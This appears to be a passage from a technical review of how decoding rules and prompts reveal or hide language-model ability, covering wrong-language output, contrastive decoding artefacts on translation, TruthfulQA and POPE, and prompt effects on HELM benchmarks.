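On M2M-100, a small translation network, the two rules together raised the average chrF2 score (a version of ChrF) from 39.0 to 40.7 over 57 language directions. Most of the benefit came from repairing failures, as it had with Anti-LM. The share of translations scoring below 10 fell from 7.3% to 1.2%, while four directions between major languages lost 0.6 chrF2 points on average. Source-contrastive decoding alone increased the number of English outputs from 260 to 375 out of 57,684. This is expected, because an English translation of the right sentence is improbable given an unrelated source sentence and so is not penalized. Adding the language contrast cut the number to 88.

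For Llama 2 Chat, Sennrich and colleagues used only the language contrast, comparing the correct instruction with one to "translate" into English. They tested the 7B and 13B versions, each with no examples and with one. One example improved the translations but didn't stop the English output, although it had stopped most of BLOOM's. The share of English output generally fell as the contrast's weight rose. The table gives average quality for English to German in spBLEU, a subword version of BLEU.

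| Weight λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF2 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 52.6 | 52.9 | 52.5 | 51.5 |
| spBLEU | 26.7 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 27.0 | 26.5 | 25.0 |

A gain of 0.6 chrF2 points is small for a failure that was thought to be common. If, at a rough guess, an English output scores about 20 and a German one about 53, changing two in every hundred outputs from English to normal German would produce this gain. The penalty either recovered few good translations or damaged others. The prompt may also have caused some of the English, because Sennrich and colleagues started every reply with "Sure, here's the translation:", which puts English immediately before the first German word.

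### The Language Confusion Benchmark

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models write in the wrong language in tasks other than translation. Its Language Confusion Benchmark has 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. In the monolingual part, the user writes in the language they want the answer in. In the cross-lingual part, the user asks in English for an answer in another language. The line-level pass rate is the percentage of responses in which an automatic language identifier finds no line in the wrong language.

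| Instruction-tuned model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3 | 95.4 |

Source-language dominance can't explain Llama 2's monolingual failures, because those prompts contain no English instruction. The tuned model never answered Korean prompts entirely in Korean. Its pass rate on six non-English languages was 6.0%, against 98.5% for the base version. The base figure makes the model look better than it is, because a base model passes by continuing a Korean question with more Korean, whether or not it answers. But tuning clearly caused some of the failures. When Marchisio and colleagues tuned the base version of Cohere's Command R on English data alone, its monolingual pass rate fell from 86.2% to 77.8%. When they instead used a mixture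 of 90% English and 10% multilingual data, it rose to 98.3%.

Base models have the opposite difficulty with cross-lingual requests. Command R's base version passed 1.1% of them with the plain prompt, 20.9% with a question-and-answer template, 90.7% with one solved example and 95.0% with five. The examples were in languages other than the one requested, so they showed the model what to do without supplying any text in the target language. The plain prompt therefore hid most of the model's ability to answer in the requested language, though the pass rate doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

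Solved examples don't help every model. For the tuned Command R, one example raised the cross-lingual rate from 68.1% to 82.9% but lowered the monolingual rate from 98.6% to 68.3%. Command R also passed more prompts when the language request stood alone (about 85%) than when it was embedded in a longer instruction (69%).

Higher temperatures make stray foreign words more common. Among Command R's monolingual responses in languages with non-Latin scripts, the share free of stray English words fell from 97.2% at T = 0 to 86.5% at T = 1 (the paper's text gives 83.5% at T = 1). The model seems to switch to English where its prediction of the next word is uncertain. Marchisio and colleagues found nine such switches in 15 Chinese responses. At those points, an average of 3.6 tokens were available for sampling, compared with 1.6 elsewhere.

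Switching from greedy decoding to beam search with a width of ten raised the share of responses without stray words from 97.8% to 99.0% in the monolingual part. But it lowered the line-level pass rate in the cross-lingual part from 74.1% to 68.4%, so a more probable output could be worse, as in translation.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

By 2025, leading models rarely used the wrong language when translating a single sentence. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested them on translation into languages such as Arabic, Korean and Thai, using sentences whose reference translations contain no Latin letters. They counted any Latin letter in the output as an error. The error rate was 0.35% for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.67% for GPT-5-Chat and 5.07% for Qwen3-235B.

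The amount of training text in a language still makes a large difference. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models for long texts in 141 languages. All five almost always used the requested language if it was among those with the most text, but they were much less reliable in those with the least. They seldom refused, so a user of one of these low-resource languages would usually get a fluent-looking answer in the wrong language or a poor one in the right language.

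The problem also returns in long tasks. In *BabelArena*, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had models carry out multi-step tasks with tools in 23 languages. They counted a run as consistent only if all the text shown to the user was in the user's language. The table shows the results in per cent. The first two columns cover travel and shopping plans, and the last two average over all four sets of tasks.

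| Model | Plans: solved | Plans: consistent | High-resource languages: consistent | Low-resource languages: consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22.5 | 90.0 | 98.8 | 89.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.6 | 74.3 | 98.6 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 46.0 | 75.8 | 94.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.2 | 61.8 | 90.4 | 86.7 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 41.6 | 57.5 | 89.0 | 84.9 |

In a sample of inconsistent runs, 91.2% of the switches went to English. Many were trivial. Of 20 planning responses that Kuang and colleagues read, 13 opened with English such as "Let me compile a travel plan now" before giving the plan. They scored task success separately, so these openings didn't lower the model's task score. Such inconsistencies annoy users, but they don't hide ability the way BLOOM's English answers to a request for Hindi did.

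Models also still give some answers entirely in the wrong language. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), human reviewers judged 972 responses from several models. They found 61.4% in the requested language, 15.4% in another and 9.5% mixed. Most of the rest were too short to have a language, such as a single option letter.

### Whether fixing the language raises the score

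If answering in the wrong language hides ability, forcing the right language should also raise task scores. Zhang and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B was about to slip into another language, a token in the right one was among its three most probable choices 99.29% of the time. The wrong token was the most probable 56.74% of the time, so greedy decoding barely helps. They trained a small network to predict from the model's final hidden state which scripts should come next, then blocked the others. In Qwen3-8B, this cut outputs with stray Latin letters from 12.1% to 2.0%, but BLEU stayed at 12.1. Llama 3.1 8B gained one BLEU point. A single foreign word lowers a sentence's BLEU score only slightly, so even eliminating such slips completely could not reveal much hidden ability.

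Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the output layer, where each token has its own vector. A token's raw score depends on its vector's length multiplied by how well the vector's direction matches the hidden state. In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens had vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens in other non-Latin scripts. This output bias is built into the weights, but it can't explain every language error, since models also confuse English and Chinese, which both have long vectors.

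The remedy matters more when a model gives whole answers in the wrong language. Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B questions with passages containing the answer. The question, the instruction and four examples were in one language, and the passages were sometimes in another. With Chinese questions, switching the passages from Chinese to English cut the share of Llama's answers in Chinese from 92.0% to 68.4%. When the passages were in Arabic or Russian, most of the wrong-language answers were in English. This is evidence of a general preference for English, because a tendency to follow the language of the passages would have produced answers in Arabic or Russian instead.

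Switching to English passages also cut Llama's BLEU score from 0.212 to 0.086, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the same model translated its wrong-language answers into Chinese, the score rose to 0.135. A mild penalty on tokens from other languages during decoding raised it to 0.155. The wrong language seems to account for about half of the lost score, and the rest probably reflects the difficulty of using evidence in another language. Both corrections are imprecise, since the translations may contain errors and the penalty also changes the model's reasoning before the answer.

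Li and colleagues' penalty multiplies the raw scores of target-language tokens by 1.1 and those of other languages by 0.9, starting after the first few tokens. Multiplying a negative score by 1.1 lowers it, so the rule only works as intended when the competing scores are positive. With Chinese questions and English passages, this mild penalty raised the score on ROUGE, another measure of word overlap, from 0.182 to 0.306. A complete ban on other languages lowered it to 0.155 and shortened the reasoning from 104 tokens to 39 on average.

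Researchers have also changed the model itself, with similar trade-offs. *Focusing on Language* (2025) reports that, in a test with 100 texts per language, Mistral-7B wrote all its summaries in the right language after 1% to 5% of the attention heads most associated with English were switched off. According to *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025), an earlier method that added "language vectors" to the hidden states made models answer in the right language more often but less accurately. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer consistent responses, its accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 61.4% to 57.3%.

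### English inside the model

Some researchers attribute the pull towards English to a model's middle layers. They use the logit lens, the output-layer readout from Lu and colleagues' grammar experiment, to see which word each layer would produce. According to *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025), Wendler and colleagues (2024) and Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found that the middle layers of multilingual models are close to English even when the prompt calls for another language.

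Bafna and colleagues tested whether models first find an answer and then translate it internally. They had Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, and read out words from the last ten layers. More than 91% of the correct final answers had appeared in an earlier layer in a language other than the target. English accounted for 48.5% of the correct intermediate words in Llama and 30.7% in Aya, and most of the rest were in other well-resourced languages. The models seem to find a concept before they find the target-language word for it, and they don't do this only through English.

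On average, an earlier layer had produced the right concept in some language for 59.4% of Llama's wrong translations and 49.6% of Aya's. For Llama's wrong translations from Spanish to Marathi, the figure was 91.1%. This count is generous, because an intermediate word could match in any layer and in any language but the source, while the final word had to match in the target language. The logit lens may also exaggerate the role of English. It uses the same output vectors that Zhang and colleagues found to be longer for well-resourced languages, so a hidden state equally close to the English and Marathi words for "cat" could be decoded as the English word.

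Even if the counts are right, they don't show a hidden ability to translate into Marathi. A model that produces "cat" in a middle layer after reading the Spanish "gato" has identified the word's meaning. But it may not have learned the Marathi word, and then no prompt or decoding rule will make the model produce it. XGLM was different, because a small change in decoding made it write good Portuguese. In a small test by Bafna and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B had about the same intermediate accuracy as the 8B model but gave better final answers, which suggests that the smaller model lacked some of the vocabulary.

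### The language of the prompt

*The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (Lai and Li, 2026) found no advantage to prompting in English for translation, although English prompts might bring out more of what a model knows if it works partly in English. GPT-5.2 translated four Spanish newspaper editorials into Chinese with instructions in Chinese, Spanish or English, and the language of the instructions made a negligible difference to automatic scores and human ratings. Four editorials are a small sample, and Spanish and Chinese both have plenty of training text. Lai and Li also cite earlier work in which translating selected parts of a prompt into English generally worked better than writing the whole prompt in either English or the original language.

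For general questions, the user's language affects the quality of the answer. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* reports lower ratings for answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. The 2026 study used a language model as the judge and checked it by translating some answers between Hindi and English. The ratings didn't depend on which language the judge read, so the Hindi answers themselves were worse. Asking in English might remove some of that deficit, but the answer would then have to be translated into Hindi.

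A score difference between languages can also come from the test procedure. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a model fine-tuned to reason in Greek scored 17.5 points lower on Greek questions than on the same questions in English. When the researchers changed only the language of the reasoning, keeping the questions and answer language the same, the difference was 1.4 points, well within chance. One version of the model had left out the requested answer line on 70.2% of the Greek questions, so the scoring script rejected those responses without evaluating their reasoning.

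### Is the right language part of the task?

One objection to counting any of these gains as hidden ability is that answering in the requested language is part of the task. A user who asks for a German translation and gets English does not have a translation, however well the model understood the sentence. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) goes further and calls language confusion arguably a more fundamental measure than task performance when models generate text across languages.

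The objection is correct about what the default score means for users, but, as with exact search, an accurate score can still hide an elicitation gap. Command R's base version needed only one example in a different language. Its 1.1% pass rate was no evidence that it couldn't write French or Korean, although it was good evidence that it didn't follow such requests unaided. If a model lacks the vocabulary, as Llama may in Marathi, making it answer in the right language would expose that weakness rather than a hidden ability.

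*LinguaMap* (2026) therefore scores correctness and language separately, to distinguish wrong answers from correct ones in the wrong language. A single translation score can hide a language error. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) warns that COMET may give a high score to a Russian translation when the request was for Ukrainian. Strict language checks, however, can flag English that belongs in the answer, such as many technical terms and product names. *TLPO* (2026), which trains models to avoid language confusion, warns that treating all English as an error may make answers less accurate.

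## When the gains from contrastive decoding are not gains in ability

Anti-LM and the language contrast are both forms of contrastive decoding. In the best cases, their subtraction produced good translations where default decoding had produced nothing. Researchers have used similar subtractions outside translation to make models more truthful, or to stop them from describing objects that aren't in a picture, but many of those gains turned out to be side effects of the procedure.

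### An expert, an amateur and a cut-off

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, wanted better open-ended text, which tends to repeat itself under beam search and to drift off topic under sampling. They ran two models on the same text, an "expert" such as the 13-billion-parameter OPT and an "amateur" such as the 125-million-parameter version. Small models repeat themselves and lose the thread more than large ones do, so a token that the expert rates much higher than the amateur should be a good choice. The score of a token is

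log p_expert(yₜ | y₍before t₎) − log p_amateur(yₜ | y₍before t₎).

In one example, the expert gives high probability to repeating "Hawaii" or "Honolulu" and only 0.1 to the correct continuation, "1961". After the subtraction, "1961" scores highest.

The subtraction alone produces two kinds of error. In the same example, the expert gives the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of only 3 × 10⁻⁹, but the amateur gives it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the token gets the highest score. The subtraction can also score a good token too low when both models give it a high probability. After "unic", both give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is close to zero and bad continuations score higher.

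Li and colleagues therefore added a plausibility constraint. The decoder considers only tokens whose probability under the expert is at least α times that of the expert's most likely token, with α = 0.1. After "unic", only "orn" passes, so the contrast has no effect. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human text on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the constraint, the MAUVE score fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

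Li and colleagues warned that their method doesn't carry over directly to translation or summarisation, because even a small model's most probable outputs are good in those tasks. When they used a small summarisation model as the amateur, the summaries scored lower than those from plain beam search. Anti-LM avoids this problem because it has no second model.

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) also removed the second model. Its amateur is one of the model's own earlier layers, read through the model's output layer. At each step, the decoder picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final layer's and subtracts that layer's log-probabilities from the final ones, under the same constraint. For a question about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" may have about the same probability in all layers, while "Olympia" gains probability only in the later ones, so the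 subtraction favours "Olympia".

They tested both methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions on topics where many people hold false beliefs. A fine-tuned GPT-3 judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. These are the results for LLaMA-33B in per cent, with LLaMA-7B as the amateur in the second row.

| Decoding | Truthful | Informative | Both, as reported | "No comment" |
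|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 62.5 | 69.0 | 31.7 | 38.1 |
| Expert minus amateur | 81.5 | 45.0 | 36.7 | 62.7 |
| DoLa | 56.4 | 92.4 | 49.1 | 8.2 |

The expert–amateur contrast seems to raise the joint score by five points, to 36.7%, but this is probably an error. That figure is the product of the contrast's two separate scores, 81.5% and 45.0%. The other two joint scores aren't products, so they must be the shares of answers that were both truthful and informative. Under default decoding, nearly all the uninformative answers were truthful. If that was also true of the contrast, only about 26.5% of its answers were both truthful and informative, five points fewer than with default decoding.

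DoLa gained 17.4 points on the joint score, although the share of truthful answers fell. The model had stopped declining to answer. Under default decoding, 46% of its informative answers were truthful. At that rate, informative answers to 92.4% of the questions would have given a joint score of about 42, so more than half of the gain came from answering more often. This doesn't explain the result for LLaMA-7B, which nearly always answered and whose joint score still rose from 26.9 to 40.8. Chuang and colleagues found that picking the earlier layer at random gave worse results than ordinary decoding, so the choice of layer matters.

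### A push towards "yes"

Models that take both images and text often mention objects that aren't in the picture. One theory is that they rely too much on which objects usually appear together. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) therefore runs the model a second time on a picture spoiled with random noise, where it should rely on such habits even more, and subtracts the result. Self-introspective decoding (SID) spoils the input by keeping only the parts of the image to which the model pays least attention. If z is a token's raw score, the decoder uses

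z(intact) + α [z(intact) − z(spoiled)].

The usual test is POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer to half of them is "yes". *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) compared VCD with greedy decoding on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model. Two of its results, in per cent, show the problem.

| Question set | Greedy: correct | Greedy: "yes" | VCD: correct | VCD: "yes" |
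|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random objects | 87.1 | 39.2 | 88.6 | 46.4 |
| GQA, misleading objects | 80.9 | 54.0 | 78.0 | 63.3 |

VCD made the model answer "yes" more often on both sets. This raised the score where the model had leaned towards "no" and lowered it where the model already leaned towards "yes".

The push toward "yes" comes from the noisy picture. Noise mostly makes the model miss objects, although it was meant to make the model report objects that aren't there. When asked how many uncut fruits a picture contained, LLaVA answered four, then three, two and zero as the noise increased. With noisy pictures, it answered "yes" to only 28.2% of the questions on the COCO set. Noise lowers the score of "yes" relative to "no", so subtracting the noisy picture's scores raises "yes", whether or not the object is there.

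Yin and colleagues then built two sham methods that push answers towards "yes" without contrastive decoding. The first adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The second changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three COCO question sets.

| Method | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 13B | Qwen-VL 7B |
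|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 85.5 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| VCD | 85.6 | 86.8 | 86.4 |
| SID | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.0 |
| Sham: added prompt | 85.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 |
| Sham: close calls become "yes" | 86.8 | 87.5 | 86.8 |

The second sham beat both contrastive methods on every model. The shams aren't good methods either, and they sometimes lost more than VCD did on sets where the models already tended to answer "yes".

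The extra points may still reflect an elicitation gap. A model that answers "yes" 39% of the time when the right share is 50% has an output bias, which calibration is meant to remove. If a fixed push towards "yes" gains a point or two, the model's probabilities contained slightly more information than its answers showed. But VCD always pushes the same way, while calibration first estimates the direction of the bias. The gain also doesn't support the claim that the contrast makes a model attend more closely to the image.

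### The constraint on its own

Researchers often report contrastive methods under sampling, where the plausibility constraint helps by itself. Yin and colleagues describe a question about a cell phone for which LLaVA assigns a probability of 91.2% to "no", the correct answer, and 8.8% to "yes". Greedy decoding always answers "no", while sampling answers "yes" 8.8% of the time. With a threshold of 0.1, the constraint removes "yes" because its probability is below 9.12%, a tenth of the probability of "no", so sampling also always answers "no". On a yes/no question, the constraint therefore has the same effect as greedy decoding when the leading answer has more than about 91% of the probability, and it changes nothing otherwise.

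Averaging over the three question sets for LLaVA 7B gives these percentages of correct answers.

| Source of pictures | Sampling | Sampling with constraint alone | VCD with sampling | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 82.1 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 85.5 |
| GQA | 78.7 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 84.8 |

In Yin and colleagues' results, the constraint alone produced 60% of VCD's gain under sampling on COCO and 75% on GQA, though they attribute nearly all of the gain to it. The push towards "yes" may explain some of the rest on COCO. The contrast also makes sampling less random, because with α = 1 the decoder doubles the model's own scores before subtracting the scores from the spoiled picture. If the spoiled picture gave every token the same score, the rule would be identical to sampling at T = 0.5. Plain greedy decoding beat VCD with sampling on both sets, so comparing VCD only with ordinary sampling makes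 it look useful when it isn't.

Yin and colleagues also tried the constraint alone on image captions, where it did better than VCD or SID. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues made a similar comparison with LLaVA and two newer models in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026). They had each model describe 500 images and measured the percentage of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture.

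| Decoding | LLaVA 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

VCD and SID both combine the constraint with a contrast, and adding the contrast usually made the captions worse than using the constraint alone. The exception is SID on LLaVA, but its lead of 1.6 points is too small to mean much with 500 images.

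They also replaced the contrast with random noise of the same average size and spread, keeping the constraint. The error rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4% with VCD's settings and from 51.8% to 51.5% with SID's. *LoopCD* (2026) introduces a method for models that run the same layers repeatedly, and includes a similar control. The method uses an earlier pass as the amateur, while the control uses a final hidden state corrupted with random noise.

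### One number for every question

Bendre and colleagues also tested whether VCD's adjustments on POPE contain information about individual pictures. They replaced VCD's adjustment for each of 9,000 questions with the average adjustment, so that every question got the same push towards "yes". Accuracy rose from 85.04% to 86.48%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, so the variation between questions had been lowering VCD's accuracy. The same replacement raised SID's accuracy from 85.89% to 86.43% and lowered that of a third method, which uses a misleading instruction for contrast, by 0.11 points. The best constant they found, which they needed the answer key to identify, reached 86.86%.

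VCD pushed LLaVA further towards "yes" on 96.5% of the questions it had wrongly answered "yes". The average push was almost as large as when "yes" was right (3.32 against 3.60 in log-odds). A probe could detect whether the object was in the picture from the eighth layer onwards. But the model still detects many objects in the spoiled picture, so much of that information cancels in the subtraction.

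This internal analysis covers one model and one test, and some contrasts do better. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) scored the two kinds of question separately.

| Method | Correct when object present (%) | Correct when object absent (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 74.4 | 91.9 | 83.1 |
| VCD | 76.6 | 89.6 | 83.1 |
| SID | 78.3 | 91.1 | 84.7 |
| AvisC | 76.0 | 93.0 | 84.5 |

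AvisC, which also alters how the model uses parts of the image, improved both kinds of answer, which a push towards "yes" can't do. SID scored higher overall but lost accuracy on absent objects, and Chen and colleagues interpret its gain as a bias towards "yes". That may be too harsh, because SID did better than VCD on both kinds of question, so the two must differ in more than how strongly they push towards "yes". Finding the best constant for the same model would show how much of SID's gain a simple push explains.

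### Truthful but uninformative

Instruction-tuned language models raise a related problem, because a model can become more truthful by committing itself to less. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested 15 methods under six controls:

1. training any learned component on data from a different benchmark;
2. using more than one model as judge;
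3. comparing with simple changes such as a lower temperature;
4. checking answers of matched length, and leaving out refusals;
5. calculating confidence intervals;
6. repeating the evaluation with different random seeds.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 TruthfulQA questions.

| Decoding | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 66 | 69 | 59 |
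| Contrastive decoding | 93 | 61 | 57 |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 65 | 67 | 58 |
| Sampling at T = 0.3 | – | – | 61 |

Contrastive decoding raised truthfulness by 27 points, far too much to be luck. But 36 of its 100 answers were truthful without being informative, compared with 7 under greedy decoding. The methods' joint scores for truthfulness and informativeness differ by only a few questions, and each score has a standard error of about five points, so they don't show which method is best.

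Sun concludes that no method of this kind beat sampling at T = 0.3, but another experiment in the same paper gives a different result. As Sun increased the weight of the contrast from 0.1 to 2.0, truthfulness rose from 84% to 93%, but informativeness fell from 76% to 42% and the joint score from 66% to 40%. At the lowest weight, contrastive decoding beat both greedy decoding and sampling at T = 0.3. That may be luck, since that weight was the best of several tried. Sun ran only four methods on all 817 questions, and contrastive decoding wasn't among them.

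The paper's headline result, that strict controls turned a gain of 7.5 points into a loss of 2.0, is for a learned adapter (a small network trained to adjust the model's output scores), not for contrastive decoding. The adapter showed the gain when 27% of the test questions overlapped with its training data. It showed the loss when it was trained on another benchmark and tested on all 817 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for that change runs from −4.9 to +1.1. The original gain is also doubtful, because a separate experiment with the same overlap produced a loss of 1.5 points.

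The choice of judge affected scores more than most of the methods did. The same greedy answers scored 59% with one judging prompt and 83% with another. The adapter gained one point with the first prompt, lost three with the second, and lost 21 when Sun used a different model as judge.

### Templates and tuning

The prompt can also have a larger effect than the decoding method being tested. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies models that start with a fully masked answer and fill in the tokens over many steps. Filling in several tokens per step is faster, and developers of methods that do this often report no loss of accuracy. Comparing these methods raises the same problem as comparing contrastive ones.

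On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaDA-8B-Instruct scored 74% in 25 steps with one prompt template. With another template that had the same meaning, it scored 68.16% in 128 steps, filling in one token at a time. The template also changed how the methods ranked. For example, Elastic-Cache beat the one-token baseline by 0.46 points with one template and lost to it by 0.76 with another. The number of solved examples in the prompt also affected how the methods compared with the baseline. All six fast methods lost to it with one example, but four of them beat it with four examples.

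Decoding can matter more than the template. When Zhang and colleagues changed only single words or characters in the template, the baseline's score varied by 1.1 points, while filling in four tokens at a time lowered it by more than 11. Testing on a single template is most misleading when the methods differ by a point or two, as contrastive methods often do.

Unequal tuning can also produce gains of that size. Min-p sampling keeps only tokens whose probability exceeds a fixed fraction of the top token's, so it is contrastive decoding's plausibility constraint without the contrast. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) reports that in the original evaluation, min-p was tuned over more than twice as many settings as top-p, a rival sampler. When each method was given the same number of settings on GSM8K, min-p's advantage disappeared.

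### Which controls the translation results meet

These cases suggest several controls for any claimed gain from a new decoding rule. The Anti-LM experiment meets most of them.

| Control | Anti-LM in translation |
|---|---|
| Compare with greedy decoding, not only sampling | Met, with beam search as well |
| Test any plausibility constraint alone | Not needed, because the rule has none |
| Try a sham with no information about the input | Met by Anti-LM(u), which nearly matched the method on XGLM |
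| Count new errors as well as repairs | Met: they roughly cancelled on sentences already translated |
| Use a second measure of quality | BLEU and COMET, but no human ratings |
| Tune fairly and on separate data | Met: six values per method, on one language direction |
| Repeat with other prompts | Two prompts: XGLM's gain remained, but BLOOM's mostly disappeared |

The sham control, Anti-LM(u), depends only on the instruction, so it uses the same list of numbers for every sentence in a language pair, much as Bendre and colleagues used one constant for every picture. When XGLM translated out of English, the sham control's average score was 0.3 BLEU points below the full method's under greedy decoding and 1.3 below under beam search. Most of XGLM's average gain therefore didn't depend on the source sentence, which further weakens Sia and colleagues' explanation.

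The gain is still good evidence of ability, because a translation is much harder to get right by accident than a yes/no answer. A fixed push towards "yes" will correct some errors even if the model knows nothing about the pictures, but a fixed list of numbers can't supply the Portuguese translation of a particular English sentence. The subtraction also fades so quickly that nearly all the words of the translation must come from the model's own probabilities.

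## Six models on the HELM benchmarks: one fixed prompt against several

Public leaderboards usually give every model the same prompt, so a model that does badly with that wording gets a low score. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a widely used evaluation framework, does this too. To measure how much this lowers scores, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues ran seven HELM benchmarks with four other prompting methods in *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2025). The first version, from November 2025, covered four models, and a later revision added two, including Qwen3 4B, a small open model.

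Three of the benchmarks are general: MMLU-Pro (exam questions with up to ten options), GPQA (graduate-level science) and GSM8K. The other four are medical. In MedCalc-Bench, the model calculates a value, such as a risk score, from a patient's notes. In Medec, it judges whether a medical text contains an error. HeadQA and MedBullets consist of exam questions.

### The five prompts

1. The HELM baseline is a short handwritten instruction, with no examples and no request for reasoning.
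2. Zero-Shot Predict keeps that instruction but puts it into a template from DSPy, a framework for building and optimising prompts. The template names the input and output fields.
3. Zero-Shot CoT (chain of thought) adds a "reasoning" field before the answer, so the model writes out its steps first.
4. BFRS (bootstrap few-shot with random search) runs the model on training questions and keeps the answers that score well, along with the reasoning that led to them. It then tries random sets of up to three as solved examples and returns the set that does best on separate validation questions.
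5. MIPROv2 also has a language model write new instructions, and it searches for the best combination of instruction and examples. One of its medical instructions puts the model in a busy emergency room, where the patient's life may depend on its accuracy.

The first three methods are zero-shot. BFRS and MIPROv2 use solved examples and the answer key to the training questions. Both add knowledge of the task, so any extra points they bring aren't part of the elicitation gap. Neither optimiser had access to the test questions.

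### Most of the gain came from asking for reasoning

Averaged over six models and seven benchmarks, the score was 60.5% with the HELM prompt, 61.4% with the reformatted prompt, 66.2% once the prompt asked for reasoning, and 66.3% after optimisation. Asking for reasoning produced 4.8 points of the total 5.8-point gain. Optimisation made the prompt about 1,700 tokens longer than HELM's and added only 0.1 points, so nearly all of the gain was available zero-shot.

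The best prompt added 2.3 points for o3 Mini and 12.6 for Qwen3 4B. These are the average scores of the first four models, in per cent.

| Prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | 64.8 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 70.9 |
| Zero-Shot Predict | 65.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 | 73.2 |
| Zero-Shot CoT | 69.4 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| BFRS | 69.3 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 73.1 |
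| MIPROv2 | 69.8 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 73.1 |

OpenAI trained o3 Mini to reason before it answers, so prompting it to reason added nothing. Its best average came from the reformatted prompt, which alone raised its score from 57.6% to 66.6% on GPQA and from 88.6% to 93.6% on GSM8K. These gains are hard to reconcile with Aali and colleagues' view that reasoning models are relatively insensitive to prompt design. HELM marks both tests by exact match, and a named output field may just have made correct answers easier for the scoring script to find. Aali and colleagues don't distinguish this effect from an improvement in the answers themselves.

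For the other three models, reasoning helped most with calculation. Switching from Zero-Shot Predict to Zero-Shot CoT raised their MedCalc-Bench scores by 9 to 15 points. This benchmark accounts for more than a third of the average gain from reasoning in the first version. The models already scored around 90% on HeadQA, so they had little room to improve there.

Aali and colleagues call each model's best score its "ceiling", but they limited outputs to fewer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, which is too short for the working some problems need. The limit may have cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working short on GSM8K, where asking it to reason raised its score by only 0.3 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-4o. Rerunning the test with a higher limit would show whether it did.

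They also give a mathematical argument for why reasoning should make a model less sensitive to its prompt. Let x be the question, p the prompt, τ a possible reasoning text and y an answer. Then

P(y | x, p) = Σ P(τ | x, p) P(y | x, τ, p), summed over all τ.

If the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning, rewording it can't change the answer probabilities by more than it changes the reasoning probabilities. A small enough change can't alter which answer leads. For example, if the leading answer has a probability of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3, their order stays the same as long as neither changes by 0.15 or more. The argument also depends on reasoning widening that lead, which Aali and colleagues assert but don't measure. It sums over every possible reasoning text, whereas in their experiment, at temperature 0, the model wrote just one.

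### "Let's think step by step"

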